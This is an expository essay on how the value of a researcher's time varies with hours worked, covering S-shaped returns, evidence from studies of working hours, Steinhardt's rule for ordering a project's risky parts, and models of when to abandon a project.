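If she had followed the marginal-hour rule, she would never have started this project, because the first hour adds only 0.11. She still shouldn't start if she has fewer than 10 hours, because she would run out of time before breaking even. A deadline can therefore rule out a project that would be well worth doing with more time.

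Now suppose that other work is worth 2 per hour. She should not start the project, even though its marginal value is above 2 between about 12 and 24 hours. Its average value never exceeds 1.67 per hour, so however long she works on it, she would produce more by spending the same time on other work. At 24 hours, she would have 39 instead of 48.

But if she had started the project by mistake and had already worked on it for 12 hours, she should continue until hour 24 and then leave, because another 12 hours there would add 25.2, compared with 24 elsewhere. She should use the average over the whole project to decide whether to begin, but once she has begun, she should consider only the hours still to come.

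Stopping at the peak of the average is right in one special case, when she has an endless supply of identical projects. The best alternative to another hour on this project is then to start the next one, which yields an average of 1.67 per hour over 30 hours. She should therefore give each project 30 hours. In 300 hours she would finish ten projects, worth 500 in total. At 44 hours each, she would have time for fewer than seven, worth about 465.

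### Concentration, risk and sudden changes of plan

Rising returns are a reason to concentrate hours on one project. If hours are split between two projects with rising marginal values, moving an hour to the one with the higher marginal value increases the total value produced. It also widens the gap between the two marginal values, so the next move gains even more, and this continues until one project has all the hours. With diminishing returns, each move would narrow the gap instead.

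The advice to concentrate holds only up to a point, because real projects eventually run out of value to add. Suppose a researcher has two separate projects that both follow the S-shaped curve above. With 30 hours in total, she gets 50 by putting them all into one project and 40 by splitting them equally. With 60 hours, she gets 80 from one project and 100 from an equal split. Splitting becomes the better choice at about 42 hours. The first few hours of a project with a convex start are also a poor basis for comparing it with one that has diminishing returns, but the convex start doesn't make it the better project.

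Neglectedness, derived from logarithmic returns in the previous section, can mislead for the same reason. On the S-shaped curve, an hour is worth far more on a project that has already had 15 hours of work than on one nobody has started.

The size of a budget can also change which risks are worth taking. Suppose the same curve gives the value of a research budget, and a researcher has $10,000, which produces a value of 10. She could spend it all on a bid with a 40% chance of winning $20,000. Her expected budget would fall to $8,000, but her expected value would rise to 12.3, because $20,000 produces more than three times as much value as $10,000. If she had $40,000, she should refuse even a fair bet, because $40,000 is worth 64 and a 50% chance of $80,000 is worth only 44. She cares only about expected value in both cases, and her choices differ because the two budgets are at different points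 on the curve.

Rising returns can also make the best plan change abruptly. The researcher should spend 31 hours on the S-shaped project if other work is worth 1.6 per hour, but none if it is worth 1.7. If the project's returns diminished throughout, a change of that size would normally reduce her time on it by a few hours.

Rough estimates are less of a problem than this suggests, because a mistake near the switching point loses her little. If other work yields 1.6 per hour, the project gains her only about 2 more in total. If other work actually yields 1.7 and she does the project anyway, stopping when its marginal value falls to 1.7, she loses about 1. She loses more if she hedges by putting in 10 hours and then leaving, because she gets 10 instead of the 16 or 17 that other work would have yielded.

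### Safe tasks and make-or-break tasks

In *Make-or-Break*, Analytis, Wu and Gelastopoulos (2019) study how a person should divide a fixed amount of time between a safe task and a risky one. The safe task yields rewards at a steady rate. The risky task, such as a grant application, brings a large reward if performance reaches a threshold and nothing if it doesn't.

Her performance on the risky task grows at an average rate λ, which stands for her skill, with random ups and downs of size σ. After time *t*, the average performance is λ*t* and the standard deviation is σ√*t*. If the threshold is Δ, the chance of being above it at that time is

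*P*(*t*) = Φ((λ*t* − Δ) / (σ√*t*))

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This curve is S-shaped for any skill, threshold and level of uncertainty. If σ is close to zero, it is almost a step.

In the simplest version, she has to fix the whole plan in advance. Suppose she has 10 units of time, the threshold is 50, σ is 5, the reward is 1,000 and the safe task yields 50 per unit of time. With a skill of 5, she has an even chance of success if she spends all her time on the risky task, so both tasks are worth 500. With a skill of 4.9, that chance falls to 47% and she should do only the safe task, while with a skill of 5.1 it rises to 53% and she should do only the risky one. With a skill of 10, she should spend about 7.4 units on the risky task, which gives her a 96% chance of success, and the rest on the safe one.

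Uncertainty can make the risky task worthwhile for less skilled people. If the safe task yields only 30 per unit, a 30% chance of the reward is enough to justify putting everything into the risky task. Reaching that chance takes a skill of about 5 when σ is 0.1, but only 4.2 when σ is 5 and 3.3 when σ is 10, because more people cross the threshold by luck when outcomes vary more.

In the other version, she can watch her progress and change her mind. Analytis and colleagues prove that she should start with the risky task, if she tries it at all, and switch to the safe one at most once. This is because she can learn whether to continue the risky task only by working on it. She should switch when she succeeds or when her performance falls below a giving-up level, which depends on how much time is left. Finding the best giving-up level requires working backwards from the end, which Analytis and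 colleagues consider too laborious for people to do.

They therefore simulated several simpler strategies and compared them with the best one. A "myopic" person judges at every moment whether the risky task is worthwhile, as if she could never reconsider. She quits too early because she ignores the value of being able to quit later. With a skill of 5 and σ of 5, the risky task looks barely worthwhile at first, so a small setback makes her quit. She succeeded in 3.1% of the simulated runs, compared with about half for the best strategy.

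At the other extreme, a person can decide once whether to start and then never give up. This strategy did fairly well when skill was moderate or high, and it came close to the best one in very uncertain conditions. It did badly with a skill of 4 and σ of 5, where a person who started succeeded only about 27% of the time and otherwise earned nothing, while the safe task would have earned 500.

A compromise is to consider quitting only at a few fixed times. A person who checks four times does the same calculation as someone using the myopic strategy, but has far fewer chances to overreact to a run of bad results. This compromise mostly beat the myopic strategy, did slightly better than never giving up, and came near the best results with much less calculation. A researcher using it would review a risky project at the end of each month, for example, rather than after every failed experiment.

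The model probably overstates the value of persistence in research. The simulated people know their skill, the threshold and the size of the ups and downs, so a bad month puts them further behind but doesn't change how fast they expect to progress next month. A researcher usually has to infer all of these as she goes. If she has made no progress for a month, the problem may be harder than she thought, which is an extra reason to quit.

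Analytis and colleagues left experiments on people to future work. Clarke and Hunt (2016) studied a related choice in *Failure of Intuition When Choosing Whether to Invest in a Single Goal*, testing 48 students, 12 in each of four experiments. In one experiment, students practised throwing beanbags at hoops from various distances. They then chose where to stand between two hoops before learning which one was the target. It is best to stand in the middle if the hoops are close together. Once the chance of hitting from the middle drops below 50%, it is better to stand right beside one hoop and hope it is the target. On average, the students stood just as close to the middle when the hoops were far apart as when they were close together.

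The students made similar mistakes when deciding whether to memorise one number or two, and when choosing where to look for a small target on a screen. Nobody in these three experiments switched strategy at the right point, although nine of the 12 in the memory experiment adjusted somewhat as the numbers got longer. Most people tended to try for both goals when they should have chosen one. In the fourth experiment, the students chose a chair from which to reach for one of two beanbags on a table, and all 12 chose correctly. Clarke and Hunt suggest they did better because they could see for certain what was within reach.

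The students probably knew their own ability, since they had spent a whole earlier session practising, so ignorance of it is unlikely to explain the failures. They may have had other aims, though, since nobody paid them for accuracy and some may have preferred a hard throw to a guess. They also made each choice quickly, while a researcher can take an afternoon to write down the hours and the odds. In later experiments, people had to park a simulated fire truck between two houses before learning which would catch fire. They chose much better on average than the students had, and came closest to the best strategy when the truck always drove at the same speed.

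## Extra hours in the working week

The quality of a researcher's hours may change if she works a longer week, whichever project gets the time. The returns curves so far describe projects and treat all her hours as equally good. Economists measure the effect of longer hours with the elasticity of output, which is the percentage by which output rises when hours rise by 1%. It equals the value of the next hour divided by the value of the average hour, so if the elasticity is 0.5, the next hour is worth half as much as the average hour.

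### What changes as the week gets longer

Tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) cites a study of over ten thousand American workers, in which people who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate than others. It also cites a study in which hospital nurses were significantly more likely to make errors on shifts longer than 12 hours. In research, a late hour can have negative value, for example if a researcher introduces a bug at nine in the evening and spends three hours finding it the next day.

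The last hours of a week can also be worth less because a researcher has already done her best tasks. This happens even if she isn't tired, but only if she runs out of good tasks. Someone who handles hiring for a small organisation may have three important tasks a week and fill the rest of her time with minor ones. But a researcher with months of good experiments waiting will spend the last hour of Friday on what she would otherwise have started on Monday, and that hour may be worth nearly as much as her first.

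Other effects make long weeks more productive. Suppose meetings, email and keeping up with new papers take 10 hours a week however long she works. A 40-hour week leaves 30 hours for research and a 50-hour week leaves 40, so 25% more work gives her 33% more research time. Longer sessions also reduce the kind of start-up time described in the previous section, because she rebuilds her grasp of the problem less often. If she works when her colleagues don't, fewer people interrupt her.

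*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) surveyed scientists early in the pandemic and found that their average working time had fallen by 11.3%, from 61.4 to 54.4 hours a week. Research time fell by 24.4%, but teaching fell by only 1.9%, and administrative and similar duties by 0.7%. Fixed overhead would produce this pattern. However, 91% of the scientists said their institutions had closed to non-essential staff. Many probably couldn't use their laboratories, so their research time might have fallen sharply even without fixed overhead.

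### Munitions workers and call-centre staff

Pencavel's main data come from a large British munitions factory in about 1916. The physiologist H. M. Vernon recorded the hours and output of four groups there: about 100 women, another 40 women, 56 men and 15 youths. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept careful records of output. Hours varied with holidays, illness, shortages of material and the army's demand for shells. The 122 weekly averages range from 24 to 72.5 hours.

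Pencavel found that the elasticity of output with respect to hours was 1.00 below 49 hours a week and 0.17 from 49 hours upwards, with a standard error of 0.09 for the second figure. The table below uses a curve he fitted to the same data, with output taken as exactly proportional to hours up to 49. One unit is the output of an hour in a week of 49 hours or less.

| Hours per week | Total output | Average per hour | Marginal value |
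|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 49 | 49.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 53.7 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 55.7 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 56.0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.1 | 0.77 | −0.51 |

At 60 hours, average output per hour has fallen by only 7%, but the next hour produces almost four-fifths less. Few workers worked more than 63 hours a week, so the negative figure at 70 hours is uncertain. Pencavel's more cautious interpretation is that output hardly responds to hours above 60.

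Part of the loss came from working without a day off. When total hours were the same, weeks that included Sunday work produced about 10% less. After Pencavel allowed for this, his estimate of the weekly hours at which output peaked rose from 63 to 68. He also estimated that 48 hours spread over six days produced slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven.

Pencavel also looked at 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings to length. Their output was roughly proportional to their hours from 25 to 63 hours, although more than half worked 45 hours or less. He concludes that how output varies with hours depends on the worker and the job.

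In hourly records from the same kind of work, output per hour rose for the first four and a half to six hours of a shift and then declined, according to the equations that allowed for a rise. The last hour of a shift still added to the total, so the women would have produced less in a shorter day.

These figures may understate fatigue, because people who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the data and those who remained were motivated by the war.

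In *Working Hours and Productivity*, Collewet and Sauermann (2017) followed 332 agents in a Dutch call centre over 33,123 working days between 2008 and early 2010. The planning department set each agent's hours from forecasts of customer demand, so agents had little opportunity to choose long days when they felt fresh. Comparing the same agent's longer and shorter days, they found that when time on calls rose by 1%, the number of calls handled rose by about 0.9%. An extra hour on calls therefore produced about nine-tenths as many calls as an average hour, even though agents averaged only 4.6 hours a day on calls.

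The fall in productivity was smaller over whole weeks, and larger for agents in their first year than for experienced ones. The fall almost disappeared when Collewet and Sauermann counted all the time an agent spent at the workplace, including breaks. This matters to a researcher applying the result, because she probably counts her breaks as working time too.

Call quality was also slightly higher on longer days. For each extra hour, the share of customers who called back within a week fell by half a percentage point, from an average of about 16%. The agents may have slowed down and taken more care, in which case measuring output by the number of calls overstates the company's loss from fatigue.

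### From routine work to research

Munitions workers and call-centre agents repeat short tasks, and their employers can count the results the same day. The workers can't pick out the most valuable shells or calls to do first, so these studies don't measure the effect of running out of good tasks. Researchers also have to choose what to work on, and a tired researcher may spend a week on a badly chosen experiment. It seems safe to assume that research hours eventually lose value too, but there is no good reason to expect the decline to start at 49 hours. It could easily start earlier in work that needs close concentration.

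Researchers' output is hard to measure directly because nobody has a good unit of knowledge. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to get around this by asking professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer duties. The median professor would pay $68 to avoid an hour of administration. That isn't the value of an extra hour of research, since some professors would spend the free hour at home. Bertolotti and colleagues also assume that doubling a researcher's time and funding together doubles output, so their results can't show whether returns to long weeks diminish.

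Successful academics work longer hours, according to surveys. *The European research elite* (Kwiek, 2015) used data from 17,211 academics in 11 countries. It compared roughly the top tenth by publications, in each country and field, with other academics who do research. The top group worked 6.2 more hours a week on average, and the gap was 2.2 hours in Italy and 10.2 in Germany.

The top group also published roughly 20 journal articles each in three years, compared with about three for the others. Six extra hours a week are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Talented people may enjoy research more and so work longer, or success may bring them more projects. The figures are also self-reported and don't measure the value of the articles.

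Annual output is a poor guide to productivity per hour. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023) reports that professors who publish more each year are not always more productive per hour of research, because they differ greatly in how they divide their time. For example, a professor with a light teaching load can publish more by spending more hours on research, without producing more per hour.

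### Pricing an hour at its average value

A member of the AI safety community argued in an online exchange that researchers make bad decisions when they price their time by dividing their salary by their hours. Much of the value of research comes from brief insights, which depend on experience, good conversations, mentoring and happiness as well as time. The next hour of work may therefore be worth much less than the average hour. A researcher who gives up an evening with friends because her time seems too expensive overestimates what she would achieve by working and loses the benefit of resting.

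The munitions data support part of this argument. At 60 hours a week, a worker who used the average value of an hour (0.93) to estimate the value of the next hour (0.21) would overstate it more than fourfold. At 40 hours, the two values are equal. In the call centre, the average overstates the value of the next hour by only about an eighth.

The point about insights holds only if they come more slowly in longer weeks, for instance because the researcher is tired or has too little contact with other people. If they arrive at random but at a steady rate while she works, 10% more hours bring 10% more insights on average, however rare they are, and the next hour is worth no less than the average hour.

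The second participant replied that an extra hour can also be worth more than the average hour, and gave competitive markets and early-stage start-ups as examples. People at the core of a start-up spend so much time keeping up with colleagues that working 60 hours instead of 40 can determine whether they are a net benefit to the team. If keeping up takes 35 hours, a 40-hour week leaves 5 useful hours and a 60-hour week leaves 25, so working 50% more gives five times as much useful time. By the same calculation, a researcher with few meetings has much less reason to work long weeks.

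Both participants agreed that some hours are worth far more than others. The second thought that finding ways to get more of the most productive hours was worth even more than adding hours. Suppose that 10 of a researcher's 40 weekly hours are worth 5 each, because she is alert and has the whole problem in mind, and the other 30 are worth 1 each. Moving a one-hour meeting from a good hour to an ordinary one gains her 4, as much as working four more ordinary hours. If she stays late to work those four hours and tiredness costs her a good hour the next day, she loses more than she gained.

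The first participant added that time is worth more to someone who already has the crucial context in mind, so it may sometimes be sensible to work at an unsustainable pace for a while and then recover. On the munitions curve, a 60-hour week followed by a 36-hour week produces 91.7 units, compared with 96 from two 48-hour weeks. The uneven schedule produces more only if keeping the context in mind raises output by more than about 5%. That is quite plausible in the middle of a difficult proof, but less so for a set of routine experiments.

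### Does working 20% less cost 20% of the value?

In another online discussion, someone choosing between careers in academic research and start-ups asked whether doing 20% less useful work would reduce their expected impact by 20%. They specified that the lost time would go to work of no value, so they would be no better rested and their output in the remaining hours would stay the same.

One answer proposed that, after an early stage of increasing returns, a single person's working week has logarithmic returns, so the next hour is worth 1/*x* as much to someone who has already worked *x* times as many hours. The hour after the 80th in a week would then be worth half as much as the hour after the 40th.

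The evidence for this rule is thin. The answer takes the rule from the value of money, where an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, and from research funding. It also mentions that mathematician Henri Poincaré worked only four hours a day and that computer scientist Cal Newport puts the limit for intense concentration at about the same. But a four-hour limit would give a different curve, with fairly constant returns up to the limit and very low returns after it.

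The working-hours studies don't fit the rule either. The rule implies that the value of an hour halves between 24 and 48 hours a week, but Pencavel found no decline over that range. Between 49 and 60 hours, the rule implies a fall of 18%, while Pencavel's estimates show a fall of 79%. For the call centre, an elasticity of 0.9 implies that doubling an agent's hours would lower the value of the next hour by only about 7%, compared with 50% under the rule.

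The next table shows how much a 20% cut in hours would reduce output under several assumptions. In the first row, the first 10 hours of the week count as equally valuable, because the rule needs a starting point.

| Assumption | Cut in weekly hours | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*x* rule after the first 10 hours | 40 to 32 | 9% |
| Munitions curve, long week | 60 to 48 | 14% |
| Call-centre elasticity of 0.9 | 40 to 32 | 18% |
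| Munitions curve, ordinary week | 40 to 32 | 20% |
| 10 hours of fixed overhead, other hours equal | 40 to 32 | 27% |

The munitions and call-centre rows include the effect of fatigue, which the question excludes. Without fatigue, the loss is below 20% mainly if the person can drop their least valuable tasks, and above 20% if they have fixed overhead, such as meetings. A researcher with plenty of good work waiting and a fair number of meetings can therefore expect to lose somewhat more than 20%.

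The person who asked also suspected that the loss might be larger because a few people have most of the impact, and one probably has to be at full productivity to be among them. Another answer tested this idea with a model in which impact follows a lognormal distribution, where most outcomes are modest and a few are enormous. If the median outcome is proportional to hours *h*, and σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale, expected impact is

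*h* × exp(σ²/2)

If σ stays the same, 20% fewer hours mean 20% less expected impact, however heavy the tail is. The loss is larger only if shorter hours also reduce the chance of an exceptional result relative to a typical one. For example, if σ falls from 1.5 to 1.4 when hours fall by 20%, expected impact falls by 31%. Nobody in the discussion had data on whether σ changes with hours.

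## Which part to do first, and when to stop

Many research projects have several parts that must all succeed, so finishing one part is worth nothing if another turns out to be impossible. Early hours on such a project are valuable for what they reveal, because finding a fatal problem saves all the work that would have come after.

### Two parts, two answers

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt says he used to start with the easy parts of a project, then often hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to scrap the whole plan, including the finished parts. Starting with the hardest part may be better, but it isn't always right, because people call a part hard both when it is likely to fail and when it takes a long time. A high chance of failure is a reason to do a part early, while a long duration is a reason to leave it until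 later.

Steinhardt recommends starting with the part that is most informative per unit of time. One of his two ways to measure this is the time a researcher can expect to save by skipping the other part if the first one fails. In his example, an easy part takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard part takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy part first gives her a 10% chance of saving 240 minutes, an expected saving of 24 minutes. Doing the hard part first gives her a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, an expected saving of 18 minutes, so she should start with the easy part.

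The other method compares failure rates. Suppose a part takes *t* hours and succeeds with probability *s*, and the chance of discovering a failure in the next minute stays the same for as long as she works on it. Its failure rate is then

ln(1/*s*) / *t*

This comes to 0.211 per hour for the easy part and 0.229 for the hard part, so she should start with the hard part, though the difference is small.

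The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about when she learns that a part has failed. To calculate the time saved, Steinhardt assumes that she learns this only at the end of the part, so an attempt at the hard part always takes her 4 hours. With a constant failure rate, she often learns sooner, so the hard part takes 157 minutes on average and the easy part takes 28 minutes instead of 30. The table shows the expected time until she has either finished both parts or hit a failure.

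| When a failure becomes visible | Easy part first | Hard part first |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of the part | 246 minutes | 252 minutes |
| At any moment, at a constant rate | 170 minutes | 169 minutes |

A training run that she can judge only when it finishes is closer to the top row. An attempt at a proof, where a counterexample may turn up at any time, is closer to the bottom row. In this example, the wrong choice adds a few minutes to her work at most.

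### Any number of parts

With the time-saved method, a researcher only needs to sort the parts by chance of failure divided by time taken, and start with the highest. Steinhardt worried that the method becomes unmanageable with more than two parts because the researcher would have to compare every possible order, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten parts, but sorting makes those comparisons unnecessary.

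To see why, take any two neighbouring parts in her plan, with times *t*₁ and *t*₂ and chances of success *s*₁ and *s*₂. If she does part 1 first, the pair takes *t*₁ + *s*₁*t*₂ on average, because she attempts part 2 only if part 1 succeeds. In the opposite order it takes *t*₂ + *s*₂*t*₁. Part 1 should go first if *t*₁ + *s*₁*t*₂ is smaller, which rearranges to

(1 − *s*₁) / *t*₁ > (1 − *s*₂) / *t*₂

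Swapping the pair doesn't affect the other parts. She has already done the earlier ones, and she reaches the later ones only if both parts of the pair succeed, which is equally likely in either order. Any plan not sorted by this ratio has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them saves time. She can keep swapping until the plan is sorted, so no order is better than the sorted one.

The same proof works when failures show up early, if *t* is the average time she spends on a part before finishing it or finding a failure. If the failure rate is constant, the ratio then equals Steinhardt's failure rate. His two methods are therefore the same rule with different assumptions about when failures show up.

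Steinhardt also compares a familiar 12-hour calculation that has a 90% chance of success with a 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Suppose these are two lemmas in a proof, and a third takes 5 hours and has a 50% chance. The researcher can attempt them in any order and finds out at the end of each whether it has worked.

| Lemma | Hours | Chance of success | Chance of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
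| A | 12 | 90% | 0.008 |
| B | 2 | 65% | 0.175 |
| C | 5 | 50% | 0.100 |

The best order is B, C, A, which takes 9.2 hours on average. Two hours on B give her a 35% chance of not needing to work on the other two lemmas, which would take another 11 hours on average. Going from the least likely to succeed to the most likely (C, B, A) takes 9.9 hours. The reverse order (A, B, C) takes 16.7, mainly because it starts with the long, safe calculation.

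She has a 29% chance of completing the proof whatever the order, and a completed proof always takes 19 hours, so the best order saves time only on attempts that fail. If she has a steady supply of projects like this one, she completes on average one proof for every 31 hours of work with the best order and one for every 57 hours with the order A, B, C.

Steinhardt estimates that sorting by failure rate should improve efficiency by a factor of two to three, somewhat more than the gain in this example. He also reports that he went from over a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months on average, but he made other changes at the same time. The gain must be small when every part is likely to succeed, because there is little wasted work to avoid.

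The rule works only if the parts are independent. If a failure on C would suggest a way to repair the plan, or if work on A makes B quicker, the simple comparison of neighbours no longer holds. The rule also needs estimates that nobody can make precisely. Steinhardt puts chances of success into rough categories, and says that with practice his time estimates are off by about 30% on average. Such estimates are good enough to rank A and B, whose ratios differ by a factor of 21, but not to settle his 30-minute example.

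### Cheap checks

A researcher who wants to train a model on a new dataset has to build the dataset first, even if that is the slowest part. Steinhardt suggests downloading a few thousand examples, reading some of them and computing a few statistics before building the rest. He calls this de-risking, and advises doing it for every part of a project, as far as possible, before completing any of them.

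The ratio from the previous section also shows when a check is worth doing. Suppose lemma C has a 50% chance of being false and, if it is false, a half-hour computer search has a 60% chance of finding a counterexample. The search then has a 30% chance of ending the project, or 0.6 per hour, which is six times the ratio for lemma C. If she does the search first and then B, C and A, the expected time falls from 9.2 hours to 8.1.

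Another of Steinhardt's checks is to build the system with a "cheating" version of one component, for example one that looks up the right answers in the test data. If the system still performs badly, there is no point in building the real component. He warns against this check when the component is the main source of doubt, because the test then leaves the researcher's main question unanswered.

A failed experiment may rule out very little. Suppose an approach has three steps, and there are ten ways to do each. If a researcher can test each step separately, she has 30 possibilities to try, but if the approach works only when all three are right, she has 1,000. One failed attempt then rules out only one of the 1,000 combinations. Steinhardt therefore tries to find out why an attempt failed, because the reason may rule out hundreds of combinations at once. He once spent months on different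 approaches to a problem before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason, although he had the necessary data after a couple of weeks.

### A rule for stopping

Often nothing fails outright, and the researcher simply has not succeeded yet. Suppose a project is feasible with probability *p*. If it is feasible, success arrives at a constant rate λ per hour, and if it isn't, success never comes. After *t* hours without success, the chance that the project is feasible has fallen to

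*q*(*t*) = *p*e^(−λ*t*) / (*p*e^(−λ*t*) + 1 − *p*)

The next hour brings success with a chance of about *q*λ. If success is worth *R* and other work is worth *c* per hour, she should continue as long as

*q*λ*R* > *c*

Looking one hour ahead is enough here, because *q* keeps falling for as long as she has no success. If the next hour isn't worth its cost, no later hour will be either. Solving for the time at which the two sides are equal gives

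*T* = (1/λ) × ln[ (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (λ*R*/*c* − 1) ]

With *p* = 0.5, λ = 1/100, *R* = 400 and *c* = 1, she should stop when *q* reaches 25%, which takes 100 × ln(3), or about 110, hours. The last column below shows her average gain over other work if she decides in advance to stop at that point.

| Hours without success | Chance that it is feasible | Value of the next hour | Average gain from stopping here |
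|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50 | 38% | 1.5 | 34 |
| 80 | 31% | 1.2 | 43 |
| 110 | 25% | 1.0 | 45 |
| 150 | 18% | 0.7 | 42 |
| 200 | 12% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.2 | −7 |

If she stops anywhere between 80 and 150 hours, she gets over 90% of the possible gain, so she doesn't have to find the exact hour. She still needs a limit, because by 300 hours she would be worse off than if she had never started.

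Even with the best limit, she gives up on a third of the feasible projects. A former colleague may later solve one of them in another 20 hours, but that doesn't show she was wrong to stop, because at 110 hours, three in four of the unsolved projects would never have worked.

Under the rule, her past hours count only for what she learned from them. If she spent 80 of her 110 hours waiting for a broken computing cluster, she has learned only as much as she could from 30 hours of real attempts, and she should be willing to try for another 80. If an equally skilled colleague has already tried the same thing for 110 hours and failed, she should not start, even though she has spent no time on it herself.

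### When the alternative is to look for another project

If a researcher's time has a fixed value elsewhere, the best time to stop depends heavily on the starting probability. If *p* is 30% instead of 50% in the example, she should give up after 25 hours instead of 110. But her alternative may be to look for another project that is just as uncertain, and then a low chance of success lowers the value of both.

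McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, find that a firm should give up on a project sooner if new projects arrive faster or feasible ones take less time to complete. It should hold on longer if the prior chance of success is higher, if it discounts the future more heavily, or if infeasible projects fail faster. Faster failures favor holding on because a project that has not yet failed is then more likely to be feasible.

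Surprisingly, the best stopping time in their model hardly depends on the starting probability, as long as that probability is below about 50%, according to *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the summary they wrote for INSEAD Knowledge. A researcher mainly needs to know how fast she finds new projects and how fast she usually completes them.

A simplified version without discounting gives the same pattern. Suppose all projects are alike, a feasible one takes 100 hours to solve on average, and finding a new one takes 50 hours. To solve as many as possible per hour, she should give up on a project after 90 hours if 10% of projects are feasible, after 100 hours if 30% are, and after 115 hours if 50% are. The stopping time changes much only at high probabilities, reaching 209 hours at 90%. The time it takes to find a new project matters more. If 30% of projects are feasible and she can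 find a new one in 10 hours instead of 50, she should give up after 49 hours instead of 100.

She therefore has to ask whether her low odds come from this project or from her kind of work. That most ideas in her field fail is a poor reason to drop this one early, but she should drop it sooner if it looks worse than the ideas she would otherwise pursue.

### When difficulty has no typical size

A constant success rate suits a researcher who knows roughly how long such work takes when it works. The earlier problem that needed between 100 and 10,000 hours was different, because every doubling in that range was equally likely to contain the answer. Seen from the start, its value per hour kept falling. But a researcher who has worked *h* hours without success has also ruled out every difficulty below *h*, so her success rate in the next hour is

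1 / (*h* × ln(10,000/*h*))

With a solution still worth 10,000, the value of the next hour is as follows.

| Hours of work | Value as estimated at the start | Value given no success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 3,700 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 9,000 | 0.2 | 10.5 |

The success rate falls until about 3,700 hours (10,000 divided by e) and then rises. At first, each hour covers an ever smaller share of the remaining range. Near the end, she is still certain that 10,000 hours are enough, so she expects to succeed within the few hours that remain.

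The rise comes entirely from the assumed upper limit. If the problem could take up to 100,000 hours, the value of the next hour after 5,000 hours would be 0.7 instead of 2.9, and the success rate would keep falling until about 37,000 hours. The success rate would also fall all the way to 10,000 hours if she started with a 20% chance that no amount of work would solve the problem.

The rule of looking one hour ahead fails when the success rate rises. Suppose other work is worth 3 per hour. After about 2,200 hours, the next hour on this task is worth slightly less than that, so by the rule she should stop. But if the task really takes at most 10,000 hours, she can expect to finish in about 2,950 more. Other work in that time would be worth about 8,900, less than the prize of 10,000, so she should keep going until she finishes. If the limit is really 100,000 hours, she can expect to need another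 23,400. Other work in that time would be worth about 70,000, so she should have stopped long ago.

Her feeling that a solution must be close after so much work is therefore justified only if she has a good reason for the upper limit, such as a slow method that is sure to work. A round number she wrote down at the start of the project is not a good reason.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an approach has not worked, the researcher may have chosen a bad approach, or the problem may be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses how she should divide her effort if she can't tell which. At any time she can think up a new approach at a cost, and it is valid with a known probability and otherwise useless. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach leads to success faster if the problem is easy. She values success less the later it comes.

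If a researcher knows how difficult the problem is, her best plan is to give each approach the same amount of work, move on to a new one if it fails, and never go back. That amount is larger if new approaches take a lot of effort to think up, and smaller if valid approaches work quickly.

If she doesn't know the difficulty, she should return to earlier approaches. She works on the first approach up to a certain limit and, if it fails, thinks up a second and gives it the same amount of work. If that fails too, she divides her time between both until each has reached a higher limit, and only then thinks up a third. The limit rises with every new approach.

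Wu gives an example in which an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. The best plan is to spend 1.06 units of time on each of the first two approaches. The table tracks the beliefs these numbers imply.

| | At the start | After the first approach fails | After the second fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
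| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |
| Success rate of a new approach | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Success rate of the first approach | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The failure of the second approach makes it slightly more likely that the first is valid, because it suggests that the problem is hard, and a valid approach to a hard problem could easily have gone 1.06 units without success. Work on the first approach is still worth no more than before, since progress on a hard problem is also slower. But a new approach is now less attractive, and she would still have to put work into thinking it up, so it is better to work a little more on the old ones.

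In the example she spends only 0.13 units on the two old approaches together before thinking up a third. Wu assumes that returning to an approach takes no extra time or effort. A researcher who has to relearn an abandoned codebase may lose more than she gains by returning so briefly. She should probably return less often and stay longer, or not return at all if restarting takes a lot of work.

In the model, she also has no other problem to work on. If hard problems are only slow to solve, she never stops thinking up new approaches, even on a problem she would not have started had she known it was hard. If hard problems are impossible, she thinks up only a limited number. With other work worth doing, she would also need a stopping rule like the one above, applied to the problem as a whole instead of to each approach separately.

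Wu also considers an entrepreneur who pays for new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur stays with each approach too long and tries too few. Something similar may happen to a junior researcher who has to think up each new idea herself but shares the credit for the result.

### How people stop in practice

Most data on research leave out the projects that people abandon. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) avoids this problem by using the public archives of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and its authors revise it until they either give up or win a rough consensus from the community to publish it. The archives contain every version of every proposal, including the abandoned ones.

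Almost 40% of proposals never got a second version. Among those that reached a fifth version, fewer than 10% stopped there. Abandoned proposals went through 2.1 versions on average, compared with 9.3 for those that became proposed standards.

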